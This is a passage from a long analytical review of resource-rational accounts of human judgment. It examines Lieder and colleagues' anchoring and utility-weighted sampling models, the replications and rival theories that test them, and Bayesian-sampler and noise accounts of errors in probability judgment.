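A harder test used parameters from one experiment to predict the results of another. Russo and Schoemaker had asked business students for the last three digits of their phone number and added 400 to get a year. The students said whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after that year, and then estimated when it happened. With the parameters from the 15 quantities, the model correctly predicted that estimates would rise steadily with the anchor. Its prediction for the highest anchor was too high, and this error may be systematic. Chapman and Johnson found that raising an already unrealistic anchor has less effect than raising a realistic one by the same amount, which conflicts with a bias that grows in proportion to distance.

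The memory task comes from *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006), in which participants who had to hold eight letters in mind adjusted less. The model reproduces this with 14 adjustment steps under load and 60 without, and its predictions of how much load would matter for each of seven questions correlated 0.96 with the data. But Lieder and colleagues fitted a separate time cost to each condition. The fitted cost of a step was 4.58% of the cost of error under load and 0.003% without it, a ratio of about 1,500. Remembering eight letters surely doesn't raise the time cost of thinking that much. The ratio need not be taken literally, because almost any tiny value fits once people adjust all the way. Still, it shows that the data only weakly constrain the time cost, which the explanation depends on.

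The model does better at explaining the effects of payment. Epley and Gilovich found that paying people for accuracy made them adjust further from anchors they generated themselves but not from anchors they were given, and concluded that given anchors work through a different mechanism. Lieder and colleagues noticed that people know more about the quantities in the questions with self-generated anchors. They fitted the model to those questions, estimated that people took 5 adjustment steps without payment and 9 with it, and applied the same step counts to the questions with given anchors. The model predicted a relative adjustment of 44.5% without payment and 44.1% with it. Payment could therefore make people think harder about both kinds of question but noticeably change their answers to only one.

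The model predicted the direction of each effect correctly but often got its size wrong. For anchors people generated themselves, payment raised the model's relative adjustment by 13 percentage points, while Epley and Gilovich reported 33% more adjustment. The largest error was for an experiment in which Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson paid some participants for accuracy and told some of them whether the answer lay above or below the anchor. With payment, the model's fitted number of steps rose from 5 to 1,000, and it predicted a 42% drop in anchoring, compared with 8% in people. Payment also worked better when people knew which way to adjust, by 21% in the experiment and 6% in the model.

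### What happens when time and errors have a price?

All these simulations estimate the cost of time from people's answers. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018), the same four researchers set the cost themselves. Participants predicted when a commuter would get on a bus, given the commuter's arrival time at the stop, the timetable and ten earlier departures. A prediction earned up to 100 points, worth one cent. Each participant made 20 predictions in each of four conditions, which combined a penalty of 0 or 30 points per second of thinking with a penalty of 0 or 10 points per unit of error.

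The first experiment had no anchor. The researchers recruited 30 people for it and kept the 24 who understood the task. For the second experiment, they recruited 60 and kept 43. Before each prediction in the second experiment, participants said whether the commuter would leave before or after a stated time, which served as the anchor. The table shows the average relative adjustment in each condition and the number of steps that would earn the most points if the model is right.

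| Condition | No anchor given | Anchor given | Best number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time free, errors penalized | 57.8% | 44.4% | As many as help |
| Time free, errors free | 43.6% | 30.0% | Any number |
| Time costly, errors penalized | 42.5% | 32.0% | A few |
| Time costly, errors free | 19.6% | 24.5% | None |

Both predictions held in both experiments. Charging for time reduced relative adjustment from 51% to 31% in the first experiment and from 37% to 28% in the second. Charging for errors raised it from 32% to 50% in the first and from 27% to 38% in the second. (The last pair comes from averaging the condition means. The article's text gives 31.2% and 34.2%, which don't match its table.) The effects were much weaker in the second experiment, where participants were given the anchors. In the first experiment, time cost accounted for about 24% of the variation in adjustment that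 the other factors left unexplained, and error cost for 22%. In the second, the shares were 3% and 5%.

People's adjustments changed in the right direction but were not optimal. When time is costly and errors are free, people would earn the most by clicking anywhere at once. Instead, they adjusted about a third as far as they did when time was free and errors were costly (19.6% against 57.8%), and more than half as far in the second experiment. They may have cared about being right for its own sake, or not bothered to change their habits for fractions of a cent. A model could include either motive as a further benefit or cost, but the experiment did not measure them. Lieder and colleagues also acknowledge that, with only two levels of each cost, they can't tell whether people fine-tune their thinking or switch between a fast and a slow mode.

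The relative adjustment of 57.8% is also hard to interpret. The researchers estimated it from how strongly predictions followed the actual departure times, which were drawn at random, so nobody could have predicted them exactly. If the information on the screen explained 60% of the variation in departures, even an ideal forecaster with unlimited time would score only about 60%. People who scored 57.8% may therefore have had almost no bias or a large one.

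The second experiment raises a further doubt. In the researchers' example, the two buses leave 20 minutes apart, and the low and high anchors, each three minutes after a bus, are also 20 minutes apart. Yet average predictions differed by only two minutes, 10.0 after a low anchor and 12.1 after a high one. If people had started at the anchors and moved less than a third of the way to their belief, as the analysis suggests, their predictions should have differed by about 14 minutes. Most of what the analysis counts as insufficient adjustment must therefore be something else, perhaps a tendency to guess a typical departure time. The experiments are good evidence that people put less effort into estimates when taking longer is penalized, but weaker evidence that saving effort is why they anchor.

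### Does less thinking mean more anchoring?

If people anchor because they stop thinking early, then limiting their time should strengthen ordinary anchoring. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, which reports four preregistered studies with 898 participants. Time limits did not strengthen anchoring in any of them.

Two of the four studies provided little evidence either way. In one, people marked distances between cities on a line, and their estimates shifted away from the anchor instead of toward it. In the other, people chose between two possible answers and showed no anchoring. A third study produced strong anchoring in estimates of river lengths. Some of its 180 participants had unlimited time for 30 rivers, and the others had about two minutes. Estimates with high anchors exceeded those with low anchors by 1,507 km without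 the time limit and 1,629 km with it, and this 122 km difference could easily be due to chance.

But the time limit may have barely changed how long people thought about each river. Those without a limit took a median of 266 seconds, or about 9 seconds per river. Those with a limit took about 124 seconds, and most completed only 12 to 17 rivers, which is 7 to 10 seconds each. They said they felt more time pressure but were no more likely to say they had hurried.

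The remaining study is harder to dismiss. It used Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, with a time limit on each question, and found the usual anchoring but no effect of the limit. A defender of the model can reply that a limit matters only if it stops people sooner than they would have stopped anyway. With no reward for accuracy, people may take just a few quick steps. Röseler and colleagues accept that nobody can completely rule this out, because the theory does not specify how long a step takes, which is also a weakness of the theory.

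Tiredness should have a similar effect, since it makes thinking harder. Frech, Häusser and colleagues (2022), in *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia*, phoned half of their 104 participants between 2:30 and 4:00 in the morning and had them answer 12 anchoring questions straight after waking. The other half answered in the afternoon. The people who were woken were much sleepier and reported less mental effort (3.7 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale), but they did not anchor more on either own or given anchors. For own anchors, the data were on average about four times as likely if waking people had no effect as if it had one. This is moderate evidence, and the difference in reported effort was not large. People may know too little about the given-anchor questions for effort to matter, but that would not explain the result for own anchors.

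Some of the effects that Lieder and colleagues tried to explain are now in doubt as well. Besides the effect of memory load, they had simulated the effect of warning people about the bias. In Epley and Gilovich's 2006 data, warnings increased adjustment from anchors that people generated themselves. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat that work. Kroworsch and coauthors found evidence in 2021 against an effect of warnings. A 2024 replication led by Röseler found robust anchoring, but according to its title, neither memory load nor warnings change it.

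*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, by contrast, found that mental load strengthened anchoring. This preregistered project tested many proposed influences on the effect of given anchors with 1,968 participants. More extreme anchors also strengthened anchoring, and people who felt they knew more anchored less. Payment for accuracy had little or no effect, which is consistent with the model when people know little about the quantity. Telling people which way to adjust also made little difference, which fits less well because the model predicts a noticeable reduction in anchoring. The project had more participants than the four time-limit studies combined, so it would be premature to conclude that mental effort has no effect. The effect is probably smaller and less dependable than the early experiments suggested.

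### Other explanations of anchoring

Several other theories predict that estimates stay close to an anchor, but most don't treat this as the best use of limited time.

In Epley and Gilovich's own theory, people also adjust from the anchor, but they stop at the first value that seems plausible. They therefore end up at the edge of the plausible range nearest the anchor. Once an anchor is outside that range, making it more extreme should change nothing, whereas in the resource-rational model the bias keeps growing. Chapman and Johnson's result falls between these predictions: unrealistic anchors continued to have an effect, but a weaker one. Lieder and colleagues object that no single standard of plausibility works for every question. A standard strict enough for a familiar quantity would keep a person adjusting forever on an unfamiliar one, where no single value is very plausible.

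Strack and Mussweiler's theory of selective accessibility attributes the bias to memory. Considering whether the percentage of African countries in the UN is above or below 65 brings to mind facts that fit a high number, and these facts then shape the estimate. Strack and Mussweiler supported the theory with their finding that an anchor affected estimates only when it was related in meaning to the quantity. But researchers have used the theory to predict both that tired people will anchor more and that they will anchor less, so experiments on effort cannot easily test it. Röseler and colleagues think more recent work has falsified it, and the metastudy's results also fit it less well than they fit adjustment. However, *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defends a role for it, based on eye movements during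 estimation. Lieder and colleagues think adjustment and selective accessibility could work together, since a person has to recall relevant facts and also search for a number that fits them.

Frederick and Mochon's scale distortion theory holds that an anchor changes how people use numbers, not what they believe. After thinking about 10%, a person may feel that 25% is a lot, and so give a lower number for the same impression of how many African countries there are. One test is to ask for the answer in another form, such as shading part of an unlabeled circle. Anchoring should disappear if the anchor changed only how people use numbers, but it should remain if they stopped searching for the right value too soon. Anchoring reversed in the city study, where people answered by marking a line, but the line had numbers at its ends and a mark at the anchor, so the result doesn't distinguish between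 the two theories.

An anchor that the experimenter provides may also work as a hint. If people assume that the experimenter has a reason for mentioning a number, they should move toward it under Bayes' rule, so doing so is not an error. The wheel of fortune was meant to rule this out, since everyone could see that the number came from a spin. But the metastudy found that less informative anchors have weaker effects, so people do seem to treat some anchors partly as evidence. Hints could also explain why paying people for accuracy often fails to reduce anchoring, because someone who believes a hint has no reason to abandon it when accuracy matters more. In the river study, the anchors carried real information because they came with true statements that the river was longer or shorter than the number given.

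Finally, people may dislike making adjustments that look extreme. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) varied the largest adjustment people could make, in seven studies with 5,279 participants. Participants were less likely to adjust by a given amount, such as 6 units, when it was closer to the maximum. The maximum gave no information about the right answer and did not change how long each step of adjustment takes. The resource-rational model therefore does not predict this effect, unless people mistook the maximum for a hint about the answer.

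An experiment to distinguish these theories would use ordinary anchoring questions with anchors that participants can see are random. It would charge participants for their time at several rates and collect both numerical and non-numerical answers. If anchoring increased smoothly with the rate and appeared in both kinds of answer, the resource-rational account would pass a test that most of its rivals would probably fail. None of the experiments described here combined these features.

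## Why do extreme events get too much weight?

Suppose people can draw fresh mental samples, unlike in the anchoring model, but have time for only a few. A few samples are often enough to choose sensibly, but not when one rare outcome matters more than all the others combined. In their account of extreme events, Lieder and colleagues work out how strongly someone with so few samples should favor extreme outcomes when imagining what might happen.

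### What a few representative samples miss

Lieder and colleagues' first example is Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. Not playing has a utility of 0, surviving is worth 1 for the thrill, and dying is worth minus one billion. Under what they call representative sampling, each outcome comes to mind as often as it really happens. A person who draws $s$ samples then plays only if all of them miss the bullet, which has probability $(5/6)^s$. So the person needs 51 samples to decline at least 99.99% of the time.

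Most real risks have lower probabilities. If a disaster just as bad has a one-in-a-million chance, as it might for someone riding a motorcycle without a helmet, the expected loss is about 1,000, while the ride is worth at most 1. Yet a person would need almost 700,000 representative samples to have a 50% chance of thinking of the disaster at all.

### Importance sampling

Pollsters face a similar problem when they study a small minority. They can interview more of its members than a random draw would include and then count each of those interviews for less. Importance sampling does this with outcomes. It draws them from a distribution $q$ that differs from their true probabilities $p$, and then uses weights to correct for the difference:

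$$\hat U = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{s} w_j\, u(o_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{s} w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{p(o_j)}{q(o_j)}$$

Here $u(o)$ is how much better or worse off the person would be for having taken the action if outcome $o$ happened. With enough samples, the estimate $\hat U$ approaches the true expected utility for any $q$ that gives every relevant outcome a nonzero probability. With few samples, the estimate depends heavily on which $q$ the person uses.

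The expected squared error of the estimate is the sum of its squared bias and its variance. Bias is how far the estimate is off on average, and variance is how much it scatters from one attempt to the next. As $s$ grows, squared bias shrinks with $1/s^2$ and variance only with $1/s$, so Lieder and colleagues look for the $q$ with the smallest variance, which is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat U) \approx \frac{1}{s} \sum_o \frac{p(o)^2}{q(o)} \big(u(o) - \mathbb{E}[u]\big)^2$$

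Giving an outcome more probability under $q$ shrinks its term in the sum but takes probability away from the others. The sum is smallest when a little extra probability would shrink any outcome's term by the same amount, which happens when $p(o)^2 (u(o) - \mathbb{E}[u])^2 / q(o)^2$ is the same for every outcome. Taking the square root shows that $q(o)$ should be proportional to $p(o)\,|u(o) - \mathbb{E}[u]|$.

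There is an obvious catch, because $\mathbb{E}[u]$ is the expected utility that the person is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues replace it with $\bar u$, the average utility of outcomes in similar situations, or with zero when there is no reason to expect a gain or a loss. The result is utility-weighted sampling:

$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,|u(o) - \bar u|, \qquad w(o) \propto \frac{1}{|u(o) - \bar u|}$$

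An outcome comes to mind with a frequency proportional to its probability times how extreme its utility is. Once it comes to mind, it counts for less the more extreme it is. In Russian roulette, with $\bar u = 0$, death comes to mind in all but about five of every billion samples, so one sample is enough for a person to decline. The one-in-a-million disaster comes to mind about 99.9% of the time.

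### Why a biased estimate can lead to better decisions

The weights only partly correct for the oversampling. With a single sample, they cancel out, and the estimate is the utility of whatever outcome came to mind. In Russian roulette, if that outcome is death, the estimate is minus one billion, about six times worse than the true expected utility.

If many people each drew one representative sample, their estimates would be right on average, but five out of six of them would play. If each drew one utility-weighted sample instead, nearly everyone would be too pessimistic by a factor of six and would decline. A person who has to decide now doesn't benefit from errors cancelling out over many attempts, so it makes sense to accept some bias to reduce scatter.

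The other example is a choice between $1 for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $99 and a 90% chance of losing $1. The gamble is worth $9 on average. Compared with taking the sure dollar, winning is $98 better and losing is $2 worse. If utility is proportional to money and $\bar u$ is zero, winning comes to mind with probability

$$\frac{0.1 \times 98}{0.1 \times 98 + 0.9 \times 2} = \frac{9.8}{11.6} \approx 84.5\%$$

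(Lieder and colleagues' main text gives 86% at one point, but their appendix has the correct figure.) Each sample then contributes its utility difference divided by the size of that difference, which is plus one or minus one, so the person only has to count how many samples favor each option. With two samples, both favor the gamble 71.4% of the time, they disagree 26.2% of the time, and both favor the sure dollar 2.4% of the time. A person who breaks ties at random therefore takes the gamble 84.5% of the time. If they averaged two representative samples instead, they would take it only 19% of the time, and would need 18 samples to do as well.

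The rule does well here partly because it uses zero where the formula it approximates uses the true expected advantage of $8. With $8, winning and losing would each come to mind half the time, and a person with two samples would take the gamble 75% of the time. Lieder and colleagues minimize the error of the estimate because doing so limits how much a person can lose by choosing wrongly, but the distribution with the lowest variance does not always give the best decisions.

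### How can people weight outcomes by utilities they have not worked out?

The formula seems circular. To think of outcomes in proportion to how good or bad they are, a person would apparently have to evaluate them all first, and could then calculate the expected utility directly.

Lieder and colleagues reply that the weighting happens earlier, when people form memories. In their model, each experience leaves a trace whose strength is proportional to $|u(o) - \bar u|$, the gap between how good the outcome was and what the person had come to expect. People then recall traces in proportion to their strength, regardless of their content. Because common outcomes leave more traces and extreme outcomes leave stronger ones, the recalled outcomes follow the right distribution.

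They imagine a gambler who has lost $1 on 1,345 occasions and won $1,000 once. The average result is a loss of about 26 cents. Each loss is only 74 cents from that average, but all the losses together add up to a memory strength of 1,000, and so does the single win. The next time the gambler considers playing, the win should therefore come to mind about half the time. (The same is true of any gamble with two outcomes if the person knows the average exactly, since the deviations above and below an average always balance.)

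The reply is plausible because people remember emotional events better, and Lieder and colleagues describe a learning rule that could produce this effect. After each outcome, the rule strengthens the link between the choice and that outcome in proportion to how surprising the reward was, and it can also slightly weaken the links for that choice. The brain's dopamine system is known to signal this kind of surprise.

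But the reply works only for outcomes that people have experienced, which excludes dying at Russian roulette. For such outcomes, the memory traces would have to come from stories and news reports, and then people might overestimate a danger because the news covers it so much. Gambles described on paper raise a similar difficulty. Lieder and colleagues suggest that large differences between payoffs attract attention, but they acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the effort of comparing payoffs, which becomes prohibitive when there are many outcomes.

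### An alternative for very few samples

Ignoring bias is justified when there are many samples, yet the theory is about people who draw only a few. Nobandegani, Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, object that the original distribution is therefore not optimal under severe time pressure. They include the bias and arrive at a distribution that depends on the number of samples. Writing $d$ for an outcome's distance from the average, $|u(o) - \mathbb{E}[u]|$, it is

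$$q(o) \propto p(o)\, d\, \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{d\sqrt{s}}}$$

As $s$ grows, the square root approaches 1 and the formula approaches the original one. With few samples, unremarkable outcomes come to mind more often than in the original. The weights also change, so when one sample favors each option, this version favors the option with the larger difference, whereas the original rule produces a tie.

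In a well-known pattern of risky choice, people offered a gamble or its average payoff for sure tend to gamble on unlikely gains and likely losses, and to choose the sure option for likely gains and unlikely losses. Prospect theory, the standard descriptive theory, attributes this mainly to a distorted sense of probability. If utility is proportional to money, the original model predicts that both outcomes of such a gamble come to mind equally often, so people choose at random. Lieder and colleagues reproduce the pattern by adding noise to how people perceive utilities. Nobandegani and colleagues reproduce it without noise, using two samples and a utility curve from prospect theory.

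However, their formula's predictions depend on the unit of utility. In the $99 gamble with two samples, winning comes to mind 82% of the time if utility is in dollars, but only 54% if it is in hundreds of dollars. Rescaling every utility does not change what a person wants, so it should not change how often they think of winning. Something else, such as the limited range of signals in the brain, would have to set the unit.

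Nobandegani and colleagues also report that the pattern holds if people expect to draw 100 million times more samples than they do, which they present as a sign of robustness. It also makes the pattern poor evidence that people adapt their sampling to the time they have, the assumption that distinguishes this version from the original.

The predictions about time pressure also conflict. In an earlier version of the theory, *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making*, Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths predicted that people's attitudes to risk would become more inconsistent under time pressure. The later paper repeats this for gains and losses, but predicts that attitudes will become less inconsistent in choices between a gamble and its average payoff, because people draw fewer samples and noise has fewer chances to change the result of the count. Nobandegani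 and colleagues expect people to make those choices in much the same way after one sample as after a great many.

### Do people overestimate how often extreme events happen?

If people judge an event's frequency by what comes to mind, using the same samples and weights, they should overestimate more extreme events by more. To test this, Lieder and colleagues recruited 100 people online and excluded 22 who failed attention checks. Participants considered 37 events, from headaches and traffic tickets to suicide and murder. They estimated how many American adults had experienced each one in 2015, with a bonus for accuracy, and rated how extreme it was.

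The more extreme an event was, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across the 37 events. The average estimate was about 160 times the true figure for murder and about 10 times for suicide. People slightly underestimated headaches, and their average estimate of how many people had moved home was about half the true number. The correlation was much weaker in individual judgments, at 0.14. One exception was serious injury or illness, which people did not overestimate even though it was among the five most extreme events.

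The extreme events were also rare, with a correlation of −0.67 between extremity and frequency. People's estimates of frequencies tend to drift toward the middle, which inflates rare events whether or not they are extreme. If overestimation correlated at about 0.69 with rarity, rarity alone could account for roughly all of the 0.46 correlation between overestimation and extremity. In the earlier version of the experiment, the correlation with extremity was 0.53, but participants gave their answers as a number out of 1,000 adults, so any whole number above zero was an overestimate for an event as rare as murder.

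As a further test, Lieder and colleagues use a study by Madan, Ludvig and Spetch that removes this confound. Participants learned about doors that paid one of two amounts equally often. Afterwards, they tended to recall the more extreme amount first and to judge it more frequent. People who recalled the extreme gain first gambled more on gains, and those who recalled the extreme loss first gambled less on losses. The basic model predicts the direction of these effects but often exaggerates the biases. It predicts that people will judge the extreme payoff to occur 83% to 90% of the time, when it actually occurs 50% of the time.

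### How well does the model predict choices?

Lieder and colleagues tested the model on gambles that people read about, using data from a prediction competition. They fitted it to one set of problems and predicted how often people would choose the riskier option in 60 others. Its mean squared error was 0.027, which was lower than the 0.084 for a standard form of prospect theory but higher than the 0.013 for the winning entry and the 0.012 for a form of prospect theory with randomness added. The model's main fault was predicting rates too close to 50:50. Where people favored the riskier option, they chose it 79% of the time on average, but the model predicted 66%.

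In these choices the model compares two options directly and weights each pair of outcomes by how much they differ. The share of samples that favor an option is its expected advantages divided by the sum of its expected advantages and disadvantages, as with 9.8 out of 11.6 in the $99 gamble. The better option therefore always gets more than half of the samples, a consequence the paper does not state. So without some other imperfection, this version of the model, like a Boltzmann model, cannot make the worse option the more likely choice.

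The Allais paradox shows the effect of the extra imperfection. Most people prefer $2,400 for sure to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But when both options lose the 66% chance of $2,400, most prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No fixed utility for money can explain both preferences. In the first choice, the 1% chance of nothing makes up 42% of the model's samples, but the other 58% still favor the gamble. Lieder and colleagues' simulated people prefer the sure $2,400 only because noise often makes the gamble's $100 advantage look like a disadvantage. They choose the sure $2,400 56% of the time in the first choice, and the 34% chance of $2,400 half the time in the second. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that real people's preferences shift much more.

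When people learn from experience, the model instead compares each outcome with the average, which can produce consistent errors even without noise. In the door experiment described earlier, the low-value choice was between a safe door that paid 20 and a risky one that paid 0 or 40. The high-value choice was between a safe 60 and a risky 40 or 80. The average payoff was about 40, so the model predicts that a payoff of 40 would never come to mind. People would picture only the 0 behind the low-value risky door and only the 80 behind the high-value one, so they would never choose the low-value gamble and always choose the high-value one. They would still refuse the low-value gamble if the safe door paid 15, losing an average of five points each time. A system that assumes a Boltzmann model would interpret this refusal as a real preference.

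People's choices are nowhere near this extreme, so the model needs noise here too, to weaken the effect. With noise and two samples per decision, its predictions correlated at 0.73 with people's choices across the conditions of four earlier experiments of this kind. The model also helps explain why people's attitude to risk depends on how they learn the odds. When people read about a gamble with even odds, they usually play safe with gains and gamble with losses. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* reports the opposite when people learn the same odds from experience, as the model predicts if the best gain and the worst loss dominate memory.

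These fits give little indication of what people's limits are, because Lieder and colleagues had to choose different values for each set of data:

| Data | Samples per decision | Noise, as a share of the payoff range | Choices made at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors (Madan and coauthors), last block | 4 | 0.05 | None assumed |
| Doors (Ludvig and coauthors), last block | 2 | 0.65 | None assumed |
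| Doors (Ludvig and coauthors), with learning | 1 | 0.10 | 64% |
| Doors (Madan and coauthors), with learning | 2 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Competition, described gambles | 10 | 0.17 | 7% |
| Competition, learned gambles | 9 | 0.10 | 12% |

The first two rows come from very similar tasks, yet the fitted noise differs by a factor of 13. In the third row, the model treats almost two-thirds of choices as random. A theory about limited resources would be more convincing if the limits were consistent across experiments, although people may well think harder in some experiments than in others.

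Surprise could also explain the door results, without any role for memory of extremes. According to *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*, people become more willing to gamble when their options are better than they expected, because the pleasant surprise releases dopamine. This also predicts more gambling among high-value doors. In that paper's data, a model that overweights extreme experiences could reproduce the pattern, but the model comparison favored surprise. Surprise alone does not explain why extreme payoffs come to mind first, so both surprise and memory of extremes may contribute.

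### What makes an outcome extreme?

Under utility-weighted sampling, outcomes get more weight the further they are from the average. Another possibility is that only the best and worst outcomes get extra weight. In *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?*, Holwerda and Newell ran two experiments to distinguish these ideas and found some evidence, with qualifications, that distance matters.

In an experiment on first experiences, Ludvig and colleagues gave 372 people two low-value doors, a safe one paying 30 and a risky one paying 20 or 40, and two high-value doors, a safe one paying 70 and a risky one paying 60 or 80. A fifth door paid either 5 or 95, which made the other payoffs less extreme by comparison, or 45 or 55, which did not. People who saw the 5-or-95 door in the first half of the session later gambled 10 percentage points more on the high-value doors than on the low-value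 ones. The gap was 22 points for those who saw it only in the second half, the same as for those who never saw it. In all three groups, the extreme payoffs still tended to come to mind first.

The 5-or-95 door has the same average as the others, so it doesn't change how far any other payoff is from the average, and the sampling formula alone predicts no effect. Lieder and colleagues also assume that people perceive payoffs relative to the range on offer, so a wider range makes the noise matter more and weakens the bias. But this weakening should be at least as strong in the second half of the session as in the first, because in their learning rule older memories either fade or count the same as newer ones. A model could allow for the result by assuming that people decide early in the session what counts as extreme.

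But the evidence for this is weak. The three groups did not differ significantly overall, and the planned comparisons only just reached significance in one-sided tests. Two further experiments found no comparable effect for probabilities. When a door's odds were unusually good or bad at first, people adjusted once the odds changed, and by the end their early experience had no remaining effect.

### When an extreme outcome is also rare

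The case for utility-weighted sampling began with rare disasters, so the clearest test uses an outcome that is both rare and extreme. Mason and colleagues found that extremity reduces the underweighting of rare outcomes, and their experiment also shows how large each effect is. They analyzed the choices of 241 students between a safe door and a risky door with the same average payoff. The rare payoff was 0, in the middle of the range, for one group, and the best or worst in the session for the other. Participants saw what both doors paid each time, so they could learn about the rare payoffs whichever door they chose.

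The table compares their choices with two simple predictions. The first assumes that people average three representative samples. The second assumes utility-weighted samples without noise or forgetting, and an average payoff of zero because the experiment's gains and losses mirrored each other.

| Safe door | Risky door | People choosing risky | Three representative samples | Utility-weighted samples |
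|---|---|---|---|---|
| +36 | 90% +40, 10% 0 | 91% | 73% | 100% |
| −36 | 90% −40, 10% 0 | 7% | 27% | 0% |
| +4 | 90% 0, 10% +40 | 24% | 27% | 100% |
| −4 | 90% 0, 10% −40 | 79% | 73% | 0% |

Utility-weighted sampling predicts people's choices well in the first two rows, where the common payoff is also the extreme one. In the last two rows, the rare payoff is the extreme one, and the prediction is in the wrong direction. Under utility-weighted sampling, only the 40 would come to mind, so people would chase the rare gain and avoid the rare loss. Instead, most passed up the gain and risked the loss, much as they would if they drew three representative samples and usually missed the rare payoff.

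Extremity did affect choices. If its effect and that of rarity add up, the four percentages imply that rarity moved choices about 35 percentage points away from an even split and extremity only 7 or 8. Mason and colleagues could match the pattern with three samples and a 5% boost to the chance that an extreme payoff is among them, a far smaller boost than the utility-weighted formula requires.

Noise and forgetting can bring the model closer to the data. Noise makes a payoff of 0 seem somewhat extreme, so it can come to mind, and forgetting lets a rare payoff of 40 fade from memory between appearances. But forgetting rare disasters defeats the purpose of sampling them more often. The version of the model with learning has had some success with rare outcomes elsewhere. In the competition data, Lieder and colleagues used it together with the version for described gambles to predict how people's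 choices would differ between described gambles and gambles learned from experience, and they got the direction right in 95% of problems.

Low stakes may be part of the explanation. A loss of 40 points is only ten times worse than the safe loss of 4, and people who overlook it do no worse on average, because the two doors are equally good. People might take more care over a disaster that mattered. They would also usually have heard about such a disaster rather than lived through it, and people tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about a gamble instead of learning about it from experience.

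## Can few samples and imprecise numbers explain errors about probability and risk?

When people read about a gamble, they tend to overweight its rare outcomes, and not only the extreme ones that utility-weighted sampling favors. Two other kinds of account explain this as a sensible response to poor information. In one, people judge a probability by counting a few mental samples and adjusting the result to allow for the small sample. In the other, they have only a rough sense of how large an amount or a probability is. Both matter for reward inference because a choice based on a misjudged number can look just like a taste or distaste for risk.

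### Turning a few samples into a probability

Suppose someone at a fair wonders how likely they are to knock a coconut off its stick with one throw. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) assumes that the person remembers or imagines a few throws and counts the successes. With so few samples, the share of successes is too extreme an estimate. One imagined hit would give 100%, and someone who had only ever lost the lottery would conclude that winning is impossible. More samples would help, but Jacob Bernoulli calculated that getting within two percentage points with near certainty takes more than 25,000 of them.

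The Bayesian sampler instead combines the count with a prior, which is what the person expects of probabilities in general before drawing any samples:

$$\hat P(A) = \frac{S + b}{N + 2b}$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples, $S$ is the number in which $A$ happens, and $b$ is the strength of the prior. The person in effect adds $b$ imaginary successes and $b$ imaginary failures to the count. If $b = 1$, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, a person who draws one sample, in which $A$ happens, estimates its probability at 67%. Zhu and colleagues also estimated a prior from how often British texts use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely". They got $b = 0.27$, which raises the estimate to 82%.

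The hedge reduces error most when samples are scarce. If all probabilities are equally common, the expected squared error is $1/(6N)$ for the raw share and $1/(6(N+2))$ with $b = 1$. The hedge therefore cuts the error by two-thirds with one sample but only by a fifth with eight.

The price is a bias toward 50%. If $P(A)$ is the probability that the person's own mental model would give after endless sampling, the average estimate is

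$$\mathbb{E}[\hat P(A)] = \frac{N}{N+2b}\,P(A) + \frac{b}{N+2b}$$

With eight samples and $b = 1$, an event with a probability of 10% gets an average estimate of 18%, and one with a probability of 90% gets 82%. Psychologists call this avoidance of extremes "conservatism". It also makes the estimates for the parts of a category add up to more than the estimate for the whole. Three separate causes of death, each with a probability of 10%, get average estimates of 18% each, or 54% in total, while the average estimate for all three together is 34%.

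The same hedge can produce the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, people read a description of Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people draw fewer samples for a conjunction because they have to check two things in each sample. Suppose someone's mental model gives 10% for "bank teller" and 8% for "feminist bank teller", and they draw eight samples for the first and four for the second. With $b = 1$, the average estimates are 18% and 22%, and the conjunction gets the higher estimate 58% of the time. With eight samples for each, this still happens 26% of the time, because the two judgments use different samples.

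If "bank teller" had a probability of 50%, its average estimate would be 50%, well above the conjunction's 22%. The fallacy should therefore depend on the probabilities, and it does. Costello and Watts, in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), point out that most conjunctions do not produce it. It is more common when the two parts differ greatly in probability and when one part makes the other likely. A rival theory, in which people average the two parts' probabilities, predicts that every conjunction produces the fallacy at least as often as chance, but in experiments some conjunctions reliably produce it less often.

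Choices are harder for the account to explain. People commit the fallacy considerably more often when they choose which of two statements is more likely than when they estimate each one separately. Yet when choosing, they could avoid the mistake by using the same samples for both statements. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of their samples, and that having to give a precise number makes them draw more samples.

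### Hedging or a faulty memory?

Costello and Watts had already explained most of these patterns without any hedging. In their model, "probability theory plus noise", people report the raw share of samples but misread each sample with probability $d$, so that some failures count as successes and the reverse. The average estimate is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat P(A)] = (1-2d)\,P(A) + d$$

The noisy-memory model's average estimate equals the Bayesian sampler's whenever $d = b/(N+2b)$. For example, misreading one memory in ten has the same average effect as drawing eight samples and adjusting the estimate toward one half with $b = 1$. For conjunctions, Costello and Watts assume extra noise, while Zhu and colleagues assume fewer samples, and the averages match again. The same average judgments could therefore come from a sensible correction for few samples or from faulty memory.

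The best evidence for this kind of model comes from sums that should equal zero, such as

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

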